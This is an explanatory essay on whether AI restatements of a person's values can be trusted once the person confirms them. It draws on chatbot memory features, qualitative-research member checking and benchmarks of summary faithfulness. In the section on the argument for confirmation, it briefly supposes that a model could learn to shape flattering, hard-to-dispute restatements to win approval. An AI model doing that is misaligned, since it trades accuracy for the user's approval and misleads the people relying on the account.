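# Can an AI model faithfully restate a person's values for that person to confirm?

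## What restating and confirming involves

Some AI systems talk with a person, write a short account of what that person values, and ask whether the account is right. This account is a restatement, written in the model's words rather than the person's. If the person says it is right, with or without edits, that is a confirmation. Language models have made both easy to produce. Developers want them because a chatbot that advises someone on whether to move to another city, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that answers their email, needs some account of what they care about. That person is the obvious one to ask whether the account is accurate, but it is an open question how much evidence their confirmation provides.

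The procedure has four steps. First, the person talks, either in an interview about values or in ordinary chats about other things. The model then writes a restatement, choosing what to include because it may have to reduce an hour of talk to a paragraph. Next, the person reads the paragraph and confirms, edits or rejects it. Finally, somebody uses the result, and the stakes depend heavily on how. If a chatbot bases its advice on a wrong restatement, the person sees the advice and can ignore it. An agent may act on the same mistake while nobody is watching. If a developer trains a model on the wrong restatement, the mistake can affect people who were never part of the conversation.

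### Where people meet it now

The most complete version is the values interview. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 ask 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when it answers a contentious question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Nearly every conversation produced a values card, a titled list of what the person attends to when making a meaningful choice, and the person could keep editing the card until satisfied. The researchers wanted to use the cards to build an "alignment target", meaning a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective.

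Social scientists use AI interviewers for another reason, to hear from more people than a human team could interview. A typical AI interviewer asks open-ended questions and generates follow-ups from the answers (*Can AI interview?*, 2026). Geiecke and Jaravel built an open-source platform for interviewing thousands of respondents this way (*Conversations at Scale*, 2025). They tried it on subjects including political views and the key factors in people's decisions, which comes close to asking about values.

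Researchers sometimes receive material that is already a restatement. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes a procedure in which participants ran the interview on their own, had the tool generate a record of it and submitted that record. It recommends treating such records as "AI-mediated artifacts", not transcripts. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), GPT-4o wrote reflections on participants' answers during the interviews, and researchers then used the interviews to build AI simulations of the same people. A research interview need not include a confirmation step. When it does, it follows an older practice in qualitative research called member checking, in which researchers return data or findings to participants to correct or confirm.

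Far more people probably encounter restatements in their chatbot's memory settings. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's current memory summary on 4 June 2026, according to the technology site Thurrott. OpenAI's launch post, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that synthesises a memory of the user from many conversations, without the user having to ask it to remember anything. The user can read a summary of this memory, type in a correction, or highlight a passage to correct. But the summary is a high-level view and may omit details, including details from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. So a user could approve every line without seeing everything the model draws on.

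Google followed in November with Gemini's Memory summary, which sorts personal details into categories such as relationships, work and preferences, and lets users edit or remove entries and look up earlier changes (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, 2026). The feature is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge got it to work on a free account elsewhere. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (2026), Ellis asked Gemini in Afrikaans to remember two cats, then found them in the summary in English, the only language the feature supports. After Ellis removed the cats, Gemini could no longer say how many there were, but it still had a record of a change regarding cats.

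Gemini also draws on the user's connected apps, which leaves more room for wrong inferences. Android Authority reported that when Google introduced that connection in January 2026, it conceded that the model might conclude someone loves golf when they are just a supportive parent, and it encouraged users to correct such mistakes.

Claude used to condense a user's chats into a single summary every 24 hours, and only some Enterprise customers still have that version. Claude now saves separate topics as the user chats, and the user can open, edit or delete each one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. By default it does not store religious beliefs, politics, health or gender identity, which excludes much of what people would want in an account of someone's values. If a user switches these topics on, a notice appears whenever Claude saves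 something about them. This notice is the closest any of the three products comes to asking the user to confirm what it saves.

In all three, users can correct the record, but the model can use the memory even if they never open the settings page and so have confirmed nothing. Users can also move remembered preferences from one chatbot to another. Google's *Make the switch* gives them a prompt to paste into a rival chatbot, which writes a summary of their preferences for them to paste into Gemini. The fourth step can also go beyond advice. Anthropic lets Claude use its memory of a user in Cowork tasks, and OpenAI may use remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has that setting on.

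### What counts as a value

Much of what these memories hold doesn't amount to a value. The user in one of OpenAI's launch examples, for instance, has preferences for a hotel with strong air conditioning and for a quiet dinner over a crowded bar. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) defines a preference as what someone selects over something else, a belief as what someone takes to be true, and a value as what someone deems important. Its full definition of values draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes them as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles".

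Klingefjord and colleagues draw on the philosopher Charles Taylor and define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In their example, someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. The restaurant should be open, and it should allow for the intimacy that the person wants in a friendship. Both criteria affect the choice, but only the second is a value, because the person cherishes intimacy for its own sake.

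People rarely talk this way unprompted. In the interviews that Klingefjord and colleagues ran, participants usually gave goals, norms, rules or slogans instead. A goal is often a strategy for pursuing some value, and the same goal can serve several values. One person may save for a house to feel secure and another to impress relatives. A rule such as "follow the word of the religious leader" prescribes an action without giving the reason for it. Slogans are worse, because people with very different concerns can repeat "Abortion is murder". Even a one-word value such as honesty is ambiguous. On one participant's card it might mean matching claims to the strength of the evidence, and on another's it might mean speaking sincerely when that feels risky.

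The two definitions do not quite agree. Schwartz's values hold across situations, while Klingefjord and colleagues tie theirs to particular contexts of choice, so a person may have different values as a parent than at work. Both define a value as something a person treats as important in its own right when choosing, which is mostly enough for judging a restatement. Schwartz also describes values as "varying in importance", and a restatement can easily get their relative importance wrong. Two people may hold the same values and rank them differently, so a restatement that lists the right values with the wrong weights is inaccurate.

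### Faithful to the words, faithful to the person

A restatement is faithful to a person's words if what they said supports it and it doesn't add, drop or reweight anything important. It is faithful to the person if it accurately describes what they value, including values that never came up in the conversation. Anyone with the transcript can check the first kind of faithfulness, but the transcript isn't enough to check the second, which is much of the appeal of asking the person.

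In practice, matching what a person said is different from describing their values correctly. Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then judge an AI's account of their values, and one of the complaints was that the AI had overfit to what they said. If somebody grumbles about work for a month, the grumbling may be true of that month, but an account of their values based only on it could match the whole chat log and still be wrong. A model can also correctly guess something that the person never said.

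In a hypothetical case, Maria's father can no longer manage alone, and she tells a chatbot, "I'd never put Dad in a home. Family looks after family. But I can't give up my job."

None of her three sentences names a value directly. The first is a rule and the second is close to a slogan. The third could be a value if the work itself matters to her, or just a constraint if she has a mortgage to pay. Here are three restatements a model might write.

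- Restatement A: "You won't put your father in a home, and you believe family looks after family. You also can't give up your job. You haven't resolved how to do both."
- Restatement B: "You value compassion and balance."
- Restatement C: "You care about your father, but your independence comes first."

A is faithful to Maria's words. It keeps both commitments at the strength she gave them and leaves the conflict open, as she did. It also doesn't explain why she can't give up the job, which is correct, since she didn't say. But A is thin, because it repeats the rule and the slogan without the reasons behind them. A good interviewer would want to know what she thinks her father would lose in a home. A also might not be faithful to Maria as a person. Perhaps she says "never" because her brothers expect it of her, and she has already looked privately at two places nearby.

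B is harder to fault, because almost nothing in it is false. Compassion is a fair guess about someone who talks this way about her father. Balance is a poorer guess, because someone looking for a middle course wouldn't say "never" and "can't". The larger problem is that B leaves out the father, the job and the conflict between them, so it would fit nearly anybody. An adviser working from B could recommend a pleasant care home with a visit every Sunday, which would be compassionate and balanced, but Maria has already ruled that out.

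C is unfaithful to Maria's words. She never mentioned independence and gave no ranking, and if anything, she used her strongest word about her father. A chatbot that relied on C might start by listing care homes. But C could still be true of her. When she can no longer put off the choice, she may keep the job and her father may move out, and an old friend might have predicted this. In that case, C is faithful to the person, and A leaves out how she weighs the two. We can't tell from her three sentences whether C is true of her.

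### The argument for confirmation

Suppose Maria reads one of these and says yes. Anyone who concludes that the restatement is therefore faithful is leaning on five premises.

1. The draft is usually accurate.
2. The model did not shape the draft to win approval.
3. The person would notice an error.
4. The person would say so.
5. The "yes" reports values that the person held before reading the restatement.

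The first premise determines how good we should expect a draft to be before Maria answers. If nearly every draft is as careful as A, then someone who says "yes" has probably approved a good draft, even if they only skimmed it. "Accurate" here can mean faithful to the transcript or faithful to the person, and the choice matters because a researcher can measure the first far more easily.

The second is about which errors remain. Every model makes errors, and a random one has a fair chance of striking Maria as odd. B is flattering and hard to disagree with. If a model has learned to write what people approve of, its errors will tend to resemble B, and people confirm errors like that without looking closely.

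An observer learns something from Maria's "yes" to A only if she would have said "no" to C, which requires her to notice the problem with C and speak up. These are separate premises because either can fail without the other. She might miss "comes first" in an otherwise friendly sentence, or she might notice it but let it go because she wants to get on to the advice.

The fifth premise concerns time. The model's task was to describe Maria as she was before she read C. Suppose she had never ranked her father against her job until she read C, which then struck her as true. She has read it closely and answered honestly, and C may even describe her from then on, but it does so because she read it.

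The argument can work even if some premises hold only partly. If people always noticed errors and said so, Maria would reject the bad drafts, and their quality would hardly matter. Nobody would need to ask her if the drafts were always accurate. Real systems fall between these extremes, so strength in one premise has to make up for weakness in another. Close reading and candour cannot make up for a failure of the fifth premise, though, because if the restatement has changed Maria, she will find nothing in it to correct.

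## Member checking in qualitative research

Researchers who interview people faced this problem long before there were language models. They condense hours of talk into a few pages in their own words, and want to know whether the people they interviewed would recognise the result. Many of them ask those people directly, which is called member checking or respondent validation. After forty years, researchers still disagree about how much weight to give the answers.

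### Where the practice comes from

The usual source on member checking is *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), by the education researchers Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba. In member checking, the researcher takes a provisional report back for "the scrutiny of the persons who provided information" (quoted in Koelsch, 2013, *Reconceptualizing the Member Check Interview*). Lincoln and Guba called it the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility" (quoted in Lane and Bourdo, 2026, *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness*). Credibility was their counterpart to internal validity in experiments, which is roughly whether a study's inferences are sound.

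At the time, qualitative researchers wanted their work to be considered as rigorous as experiments and surveys, and using a named procedure such as member checking helped. Reviewers soon began to look for it. Barbour (2001), in *Checklists for improving rigour in qualitative research*, had heard from several researchers who believed that particular journals required procedures like it, though Barbour suspected them of exaggerating. In 2007 COREQ, a checklist for reporting interview studies, recognised member checking as a method of rigour. Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, are still trying to persuade reviewers otherwise, and list "Qualitative research requires member checking" among ten common misperceptions.

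Researchers publish little about how they carry out member checking or what results from it, although *Rethinking Member Checking* (2026) describes it as the "gold standard" of the field. Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Member checking*, found that publications seldom give the procedure and its outcome more than a sentence. Most methods textbooks mention it in passing or not at all, according to Lane and Bourdo. So it is hard to find out how often participants disagree, which readers need to know to interpret participants' agreement.

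### What participants see

What a member check can validate depends on what the researcher shows the participant. Suppose Maria had said her three sentences to a researcher interviewing people with ageing parents.

The researcher might send Maria the transcript. She could correct any misheard words, and if she found nothing to correct, the researcher could claim to have an accurate record. Birt and colleagues point out that her approval wouldn't support any claim about the analysis, which comes later. Maria could approve every word of her transcript and the researcher could still write restatement C. The check can also change the data, because participants may delete passages they think make them look bad. McKim, in *Meaningful Member-Checking*, describes returning transcripts as easy for both sides, which probably helps explain why it is common.

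Or the researcher might write an interpretation of Maria's interview alone and go over it with her. This is much closer to a restatement. *Using qualitative Health Research methods to improve patient and public involvement* phrases the question for her as "have I understood correctly what you intended to communicate to me?", and nobody can answer that better than she can. Her yes covers only her own interview, though, and the researcher still has to combine it with everybody else's. Birt and colleagues also warn that people may find it hard to disagree with an interpretation in front of the researcher.

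A third option is to send everyone the findings from the whole sample at the end, such as "carers felt torn between their job and their parent". Maria can say whether this matches her experience, but not whether it matches anyone else's. Agreement from many participants would support the finding more than hers alone, provided that those who didn't answer don't differ from those who did, which is often hard to establish. Birt and colleagues describe a brain injury study whose seven participants were invited to a focus group on its results. Two didn't come, and the paper doesn't report which two.

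Some researchers check their interpretations with participants during the interview or right after it. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), the interviewers asked "Is that a fair interpretation?" as they went along and encouraged people to correct them. *Seeking support or avoiding it*, a study of university students in Honduras, asked each student right after the interview to confirm a summary of its key points. An AI system that shows someone a restatement to confirm follows nearly the same procedure, but without a human interviewer.

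### The melanoma study

Birt and colleagues describe a member check in enough detail for outsiders to judge it, which is unusual. They interviewed 63 people within ten weeks of a melanoma diagnosis about how the patients had made sense of a change in their skin and decided to get help. After analysing all the interviews, they wrote a four-page summary in everyday language. Each page covered one theme, with anonymous quotations and blank space for comments.

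Specialist nurses then checked the list of participants and found that two had died and seven were too ill. They were unsure of the addresses of another four. The remaining 50 received the summary by post, with a copy to keep and a stamped envelope. In a cover letter, Birt and colleagues explained that these were interim results and asked participants whether the results resonated with their experience and whether they wanted to change anything. The researchers saw this as giving participants permission to disagree.

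Twenty-eight people returned the document, 16 with substantial comments, eight with minimal ones and four with none. Most agreed with the statements in it, and only a couple of people rejected any. One person replied "not in my case" to the statement that people sometimes think a skin change isn't serious enough for the doctor. Another also answered no, but added that the rushed atmosphere at the surgery kept them away, which the researchers took as support for their finding about health care factors. The researchers had planned to reanalyse any theme that participants couldn't recognise, but never had to.

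This agreement may not represent everyone interviewed. Twenty-eight out of 50 is a respectable return for a postal form, but it is only 44% of the original sample, and only a quarter of the people interviewed wrote anything substantial. Those who replied were similar to the full sample in gender, age and type of melanoma, although younger people were less likely to reply. They may still have differed in their opinions, because anyone who found the summary wrong, dull or upsetting could simply not send it back. The seven people who were too ill to receive it may also have looked back differently on the time before their diagnosis.

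The summary was also hard to disagree with. The sample page that Birt and colleagues published has one paragraph about people who knew little about melanoma and another about people who were very aware of it, for instance because their mother had had it. Nearly any patient could find themselves somewhere on that page. The statements at the bottom concern what "most people" do and what "few people" understand, so a patient who checked their moles every week could honestly agree that most people don't. The page resembles restatement B in this respect. The researchers had no reason to include a statement they knew to be wrong, but without one we can't tell how many of the 28 would have failed to correct a mistake.

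Deference is another possible explanation. Birt and colleagues cite Estroff's 1995 suggestion that patients may accept whatever a researcher says, just as they accept a clinician's treatment decisions. The melanoma study had some protection against this. Participants read the summary at home with a letter telling them they could make changes, and 24 of the 28 wrote at least something. But hospital nurses had recruited them, and the form included the question "Do you agree?", which encourages acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. The responses don't show whether patients agreed because they recognised themselves in the summary or because they trusted the researchers to be right.

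Other studies report the same pattern. In *Clinician perspectives on the process of change in an adolescent eating disorder*, ten of twelve participants replied to a short summary, and all ten confirmed it without suggesting a change. Two of the study's principal investigators were also participants, and one of them led the clinical team. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) gave a 15-page report to the 12 of their 21 interviewees who agreed to take part, then went through every finding with each of them and asked whether anything seemed inaccurate, overstated or missing. The researchers did not have to change any interpretations. Asking people for errors is surely better than asking whether a summary resonates, but when a check finds no errors, it could mean either that the researchers worked carefully or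 that the check rarely catches mistakes.

### Why some researchers would drop it

Birt and colleagues name Sandelowski, Barbour and Morse as critics who question whether member checking validates findings. Sandelowski, in a 1993 article with "rigor mortis" in its title, worried that such techniques might constrain the qualitative researcher. Barbour calls respondent validation a "technical fix" that doesn't make a study rigorous by itself. Researchers want an overview while respondents have individual concerns, so their accounts can seem to conflict. A researcher who drops an interpretation and accepts the respondents' version at face value may have a cosy relationship with them, but Barbour thinks this can lead to collusion.

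Morse discouraged member checking altogether. Lane and Bourdo report her 2015 argument, which is mostly about what happens when a participant objects to the analysis. An objection puts the researcher in an "awkward position", with no clear rule for resolving it. Morse held that researchers' judgement of the analysis has to count for more than the participant's because researchers know the theory and the methods. If she is right, a participant's objection changes nothing, and it is difficult to see how their agreement could count for much either. Birt and colleagues reply that when a study is about people's experiences and might change how doctors treat them, those people should be able to find their experiences in the results.

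People may also endorse an interpretation without understanding it. Koelsch retells a case from the sociologist Michael Bloor in which a participant warmly endorsed a researcher's interpretation. Further questioning showed that the participant had missed the central argument and was enthusiastic about a very minor point. Without those further questions, the researcher would have recorded the first answer as a confirmation.

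Delay also causes problems. Koelsch returned an analysis to participants more than a year after starting to collect data. One participant, given the pseudonym Kira, couldn't remember saying the things in it. She thought she had changed, not that Koelsch had altered her words. A participant in that position might reject an account that was accurate when the researcher wrote it. *Because my brain isn’t as active as it should be*, an interview study of people with a progressive brain condition, raised the same concern, and forgetting was a bigger problem for its participants. The researchers took their findings to two support groups instead. The groups found the themes compatible with their own experience, but they could not say what the interviewees had meant.

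*Member checking and Heideggerian phenomenology* argues that researchers often use member checking to cover for poor interviewing. Nevedal and colleagues make the same point more politely. They recommend that interviewers prioritize asking clarifying questions during the conversation, while a misunderstanding is still easy to fix, over checking afterwards.

### Why others keep it

Many defenders of member checking concede much of this but keep the practice for other reasons. Lane and Bourdo, citing Thomas (2017) among others, list representation, participation, and personal or social change as possible goals besides accuracy. They also cite Motulsky (2021) on the burden member checking places on people and the embarrassment or pain it can cause. According to Researcher.Life's *Member Checking in Qualitative Research*, Motulsky also warns that the practice doesn't guarantee rigour.

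Lane and Bourdo's own argument is ethical, and it draws on their experiences as researcher and participant. Bourdo was the principal of an elementary school where Lane spent nine months studying a reform that set her against some of her teachers. When Lane sent her the finished case study, she read it within five hours and replied that parts had been tough to relive. When they met, she corrected some minor mistakes and omissions and agreed with the findings overall. Lane admits that he put off that meeting for months and that he secretly hopes participants will decline to read what he writes about them. Lane and Bourdo distinguish empirical trustworthiness, which means getting the account right, from relational trustworthiness, which means protecting the people who let a researcher in. Bourdo had a claim to read the account and challenge it whether or not this made it more accurate.

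In *Re-Envisioning Member Checking and Communicating Results as Accountability Practice in Qualitative Research*, Naidu and Prose (2018) argue against treating member checking as a validity practice. They studied a community organisation in rural South Africa and built their checks into the interviews and observations. They write that participants see what researchers call data as personal information about their lives.

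A check can also bring in new information. Eleven of the melanoma patients had said in interviews that a health professional initially reassured them about the lesion, so Birt and colleagues used the form to ask everybody what advice would have helped them monitor their moles. Some wanted leaflets or websites, and others said they wouldn't have looked for anything. In *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, six Indigenous participants in a Canadian health study worked through the analysis with researchers, using construction paper, posterboard and markers. In response to their comments, the researchers revised concepts that didn't fit and merged some that overlapped. The format of the check may matter, since these participants had material they could rearrange, while the melanoma patients were given statements to agree with.

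Other researchers want participants to reflect. After Kira, Koelsch designed a study of young women's confusing or nonconsensual sexual experiences and included their reactions to the write-up in the data. One of the five participants shared her write-up with her parents. Another said that the text "clicked" when she reached the conclusion. Urry, Chur-Hansen and Scholz (2024) describe this shift in their title, *From member checking to collaborative reflection*.

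### Whether there is a fact to check

Much of this disagreement comes from different views of what an interview produces. Checking an account for accuracy makes sense only if what it describes exists independently of the account.

Birt and colleagues are subtle realists, meaning they believe that things exist independently of us but that we understand them only through people's accounts. Some of their patients might describe a melanoma as a small spot when the laboratory had measured it at 5 millimetres or more. The interviewers knew the measurement and didn't argue. A member check is a sensible way to confirm what the patient thought the spot was while deciding whether to see a doctor, because the patient is the best witness available, but nobody would use one to settle the spot's size.

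In 2006 Cho and Trent introduced two terms that researchers still use. As Koelsch explains them, transactional validity means that researcher and participant go back over the facts, feelings and values they discussed to reach a more accurate account that both accept. Accuracy here means matching how the participant sees reality. Transformational validity means that the research leads to social change, and on this view the interview helps to create the truth it reports. Kira's changed outlook is a nuisance for a researcher who wants transactional validity but could please one who wants transformation. According to *Validity in Qualitative Research Revisited*, a retrospective written 14 years after their article, Cho and Trent thought that neither kind was sufficient alone.

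Post-structuralists doubt that there is a stable truth to confirm. *The intersection between logical empiricism and qualitative nursing research* objects that member checking creates a hierarchy in which one party has to validate the other's interpretation, even though people's understanding keeps changing and language is an unreliable medium for experience. This is nearly the reverse of Morse's position, since she wanted validity but thought participants were the wrong judges of it.

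Values are an awkward case for both, because the argument for confirmation holds only if Maria had her values before she read the restatement. On the co-construction view, she may instead have worked them out with the interviewer.

### Checks on analyses that used AI

Qualitative researchers have begun to use language models for part of their analysis, and a few have also done member checks. *Neo-Grounded Theory* (2025) describes a method in which AI agents and a clustering algorithm build theories from interviews. The researchers shared the resulting frameworks with participants "where feasible" and report that those who reviewed them "provided valuable validation of theoretical authenticity". They describe this check in two sentences and give no numbers.

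For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026), Stolze interviewed five software practitioners. He used ChatGPT to translate German excerpts into English paraphrases, find recurring phrases and draft preliminary summaries of themes, but made the coding decisions himself. In March 2026 he presented the preliminary findings to four of the five practitioners, who "confirmed, qualified, or contradicted specific claims". Some examples and reframings in the published paper come from that session.

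Participants sometimes contradict findings when someone shows them an early version and discusses it with them. Unfortunately, the paper does not list the claims they contradicted, which might have shown whether the problem was in ChatGPT's paraphrases or in Stolze's reading of them. One of the four, Strässle, later became a co-author, so the group was not made up entirely of outsiders.

The member check didn't catch every error, either. While preparing the final version, Stolze had Claude compare every direct quotation with the transcripts, which revealed that the paper had credited several to the wrong participant. The four participants may never have seen those quotations. Still, the misattributions show that a comparison with the transcript can catch some errors in faithfulness to the words without asking anyone.

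### What carries over to a restatement

Much of the case against member checking doesn't apply to an AI restatement. The restatement describes one person and draws on that person's own words, so nobody has to find themselves in a synthesis of 63 interviews. It is also much shorter than a 15-page report. If the model shows it at the end of the conversation, Maria still remembers what she said and hasn't had a year to change. Morse's argument about rank is also weaker here. A trained researcher may understand melanoma patients as a group better than any one of them does, but there is no comparable reason to trust a model over Maria about what she meant. As the example of restatement C allowed, she could still be wrong about herself and reject an accurate restatement.

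Only an immediate check has these advantages. Delay becomes a problem again when a chatbot assembles a memory summary from months of conversations. Someone who opens the summary after a year may be in Kira's position, unsure whether an unfamiliar entry is the model's mistake or an accurate record of who they used to be. Users who never open the settings page are like the 22 patients who never returned the form, in that their silence doesn't show whether they agree.

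An immediate check also has a drawback. The melanoma patients had months between interview and summary, and they could read the summary at home with nobody waiting. Maria would answer minutes after talking, in whatever mood the conversation left her. Her answer would therefore be better evidence of whether the model understood what she said than of whether it captured her values, since she might describe herself differently next month.

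The ethical case for member checking applies almost unchanged to chatbots. A chatbot's record of what Maria cares about is personal information about her life, to borrow Naidu and Prose's point, and she should be able to see and correct it even if her confirmation proved nothing. People may also defer to a chatbot, though Estroff's explanation of deference relied on the authority of medicine, and any authority a chatbot has comes from a different source.

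Researchers also rarely have to rely on the participant's answer alone. In the melanoma study, two researchers coded the data independently, people who had lived with melanoma read some of the transcripts, and clinicians commented on early findings. Bloor's researcher could ask another question when the first answer seemed too easy. A chatbot that shows Maria a paragraph and a confirm button may have no evidence except whether she presses it.

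## How faithful model summaries are

The argument for confirmation assumes that the model's draft is usually accurate. Researchers have tested this mostly on summaries of things other than values, such as meetings, medical consultations and scientific papers.

### Errors that matter for values

Maria told the chatbot, "I'd never put Dad in a home. Family looks after family. But I can't give up my job." A model can misstate her values in at least seven ways, even when summarizing only these three sentences.

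| Error | What a model might write | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "You'd never put your father in a home, and you believe family looks after family." | The job is missing. |
| Overgeneralisation | "You're opposed to care homes." | She was talking about one man. |
| Wrong strength | "You'd prefer not to put your father in a home." | She said "never". |
| Conflict smoothed over | "You want to care for your father in a way that fits around your job." | She didn't say the two could fit together. |
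| Unstated inference | "You'd feel guilty if strangers looked after him." | This is plausible, but she didn't mention guilt. |
| Silence read as indifference | "Money isn't a major concern for you." | She hasn't mentioned money, and she may need the job to pay a mortgage. |
| Replaced terms | "You value filial duty and professional fulfilment." | She may be thinking of love, not duty, and the job may not fulfil her at all. |

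The omission is hard to spot because everything left in the sentence is true. The smoothed-over conflict may do the most damage, since an adviser would start looking for an arrangement that suits everyone when Maria hasn't said that one exists. A model that has to score a fixed list of values can easily misread a person's silence about one of them. For example, the chatbot tested by Yun and colleagues gave one man 2 out of 6 for caring about his country's security, which he had rated 5. Some unstated inferences also flatter the person, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

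Similar errors turn up in existing systems that interview people or remember them. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes an AI agent that interviews authors about their papers and another that records what they said. The system might record an author's reported 94.3% accuracy as "high accuracy". It also sometimes confused work an author built on with work the author contrasted with their own. This was a preliminary test on five papers, but a model that replaces exact figures with vague terms might also weaken "never" to "reluctant", and one that misreads how two papers relate might omit the "but" between Maria's father and her job.

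Memory systems must also deal with people changing their minds. In an example from *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a user who has become fascinated by parrots mentions having disliked them before, and the system stores "Dislikes parrots". In another, the chatbot gets a friend's name wrong, the user corrects it, and the system saves the wrong name. Chen and colleagues built artificial conversations averaging more than a thousand turns per user, and found that existing memory systems accumulate errors as they extract and update memories, then carry those errors into later answers.

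### How researchers measure faithfulness

The usual method is to split a summary into small claims and check each one against the source. Restatement C, "You care about your father, but your independence comes first", contains three claims: that Maria cares about her father, that she values independence, and that independence ranks higher. Her words support only the first, so C scores one out of three.

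That score doesn't reflect what C leaves out. To measure omission, a researcher has to list the key facts in the source and count how many appear in the summary. Maria's are her refusal to use a home, her belief about family and the job she can't give up. C contains none of them. The two scores are:

- faithfulness = supported claims in the summary ÷ all claims in the summary
- completeness = key facts that appear in the summary ÷ all key facts in the source

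Researchers use "faithfulness" for the first score alone, but a restatement that is faithful to a person's words needs to do well on both. It also needs to give each point the right weight, which neither score measures. A summary with four sentences about Maria's job and half a sentence about her father could get full marks on both scores.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, applied both measures to 50,400 summaries, using models for most of the evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts in each conversation, then reviewed its list. Four of the researchers checked the facts it rejected and restored only those they all considered key. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the summaries into about 1.1 million claims and checked them against the conversations.

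People checked a sample of the same claims. DeepSeek's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was 87% when measured against their judgements. This is good for an automatic checker, but most claims are supported, so wrongly flagging even a modest share of them could account for much of the apparent error. The differences between models are therefore probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

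Completeness also depends on who decides which facts are key. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two leading models grade the importance of the same medical details. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set. Such a rubric is possible in medicine because doctors know which facts affect treatment, but nobody could write one for Maria without asking her.

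Many developers skip the list of key facts and ask another model whether a summary is accurate and complete. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works at the evaluation company Composo, tested such judges on clinical notes. They took notes that matched the transcript, made copies with a single error, and had judges score both versions. Guessing would give the flawed copy the lower score half the time. Across eight judge designs, the flawed copy scored lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission.

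Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge can look up an added claim, while an omission leaves no text to check. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, has to treat missed turns as a special case for a similar reason. A judge can match each of its other errors to a sentence in the summary, but a missed turn appears only in the conversation.

Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of notes with an omission. It also wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. Neither method worked when the fact missing from one part of the note still appeared in another. Unlike these judges, human reviewers don't seem to find omissions harder to catch than factual errors. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages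 to patients caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of factual errors.

Public rankings can hide omissions too. Vectara, which builds AI search tools, has tracked models' hallucination rates since 2023, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. A hallucination here is content that the source doesn't support, so a model could move up such a ranking by writing less.

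### How well models summarise conversations

Some researchers think language models have largely solved summarisation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) traces this view to reports that both people and model judges tend to prefer model summaries to human ones, and that model summaries contain fewer hallucinations. It objects that model judges may favour text like their own, and that hallucination counts can treat background a human writer added deliberately the same as something a model made up.

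Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that models' summaries are mostly accurate but often incomplete. They gave 28 models 1,800 conversations with the instruction "Summarize the above conversation". Depending on the model, the conversation supported 91% to 96% of the claims in the summaries, but the summaries contained only 42% to 82% of the key facts. The instruction didn't specify a length, which probably explains some of the omissions, since shorter summaries have less room for key facts. GPT-5's scores show some improvement over those of the older GPT-4o.

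| Type of conversation | Key facts kept, GPT-4o | Key facts kept, GPT-5 | Claims supported, GPT-4o | Claims supported, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 74.1% | 81.8% | 93.9% | 93.1% |
| Media interview | 50.4% | 70.1% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Healthcare | 73.7% | 91.2% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Meeting | 36.5% | 80.7% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| All six types tested | 59.6% | 81.7% | 96.3% | 96.4% |

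GPT-5 keeps far more of what people said, but its claims are no better supported. Everyday chats were the shortest conversations in the test, yet they produced the most unsupported claims, perhaps because people talking casually, as Maria does, leave a lot unsaid and the model fills it in. Media interviews are probably the closest in form to an interview about values, and GPT-5 dropped more key facts from them than from any other type of conversation.

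In other recent tests too, the more accurate models didn't necessarily cover more. In *SAUCE* (2026), GPT-4o wrote the most accurate summaries of translated conversations but covered less detail than the other three models. DeepSeek-R1 covered the most and was the least accurate. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had models answer questions about cancer research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't make up or distort anything in 75 answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more than any other model tested. The smaller models omitted less overall, the reverse of what Zhou and colleagues found. The models also tended to omit the same information, so comparing two models' drafts might not reveal what both have missed.

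Products that doctors already use show how these rates add up over a whole document. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded conversations. Of the 565 notes, 31% had at least one verified failure, or 25% excluding invented identity details and dates. Two of the products described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations, presumably because clinical notes usually include one. A model that has seen many descriptions of people's values could likewise fill in a restatement with whatever such descriptions usually say.

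Human summaries are not a perfect standard either. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes from two public collections, which are meant to serve as correct answers, and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. People also drop the words that show how sure somebody was. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

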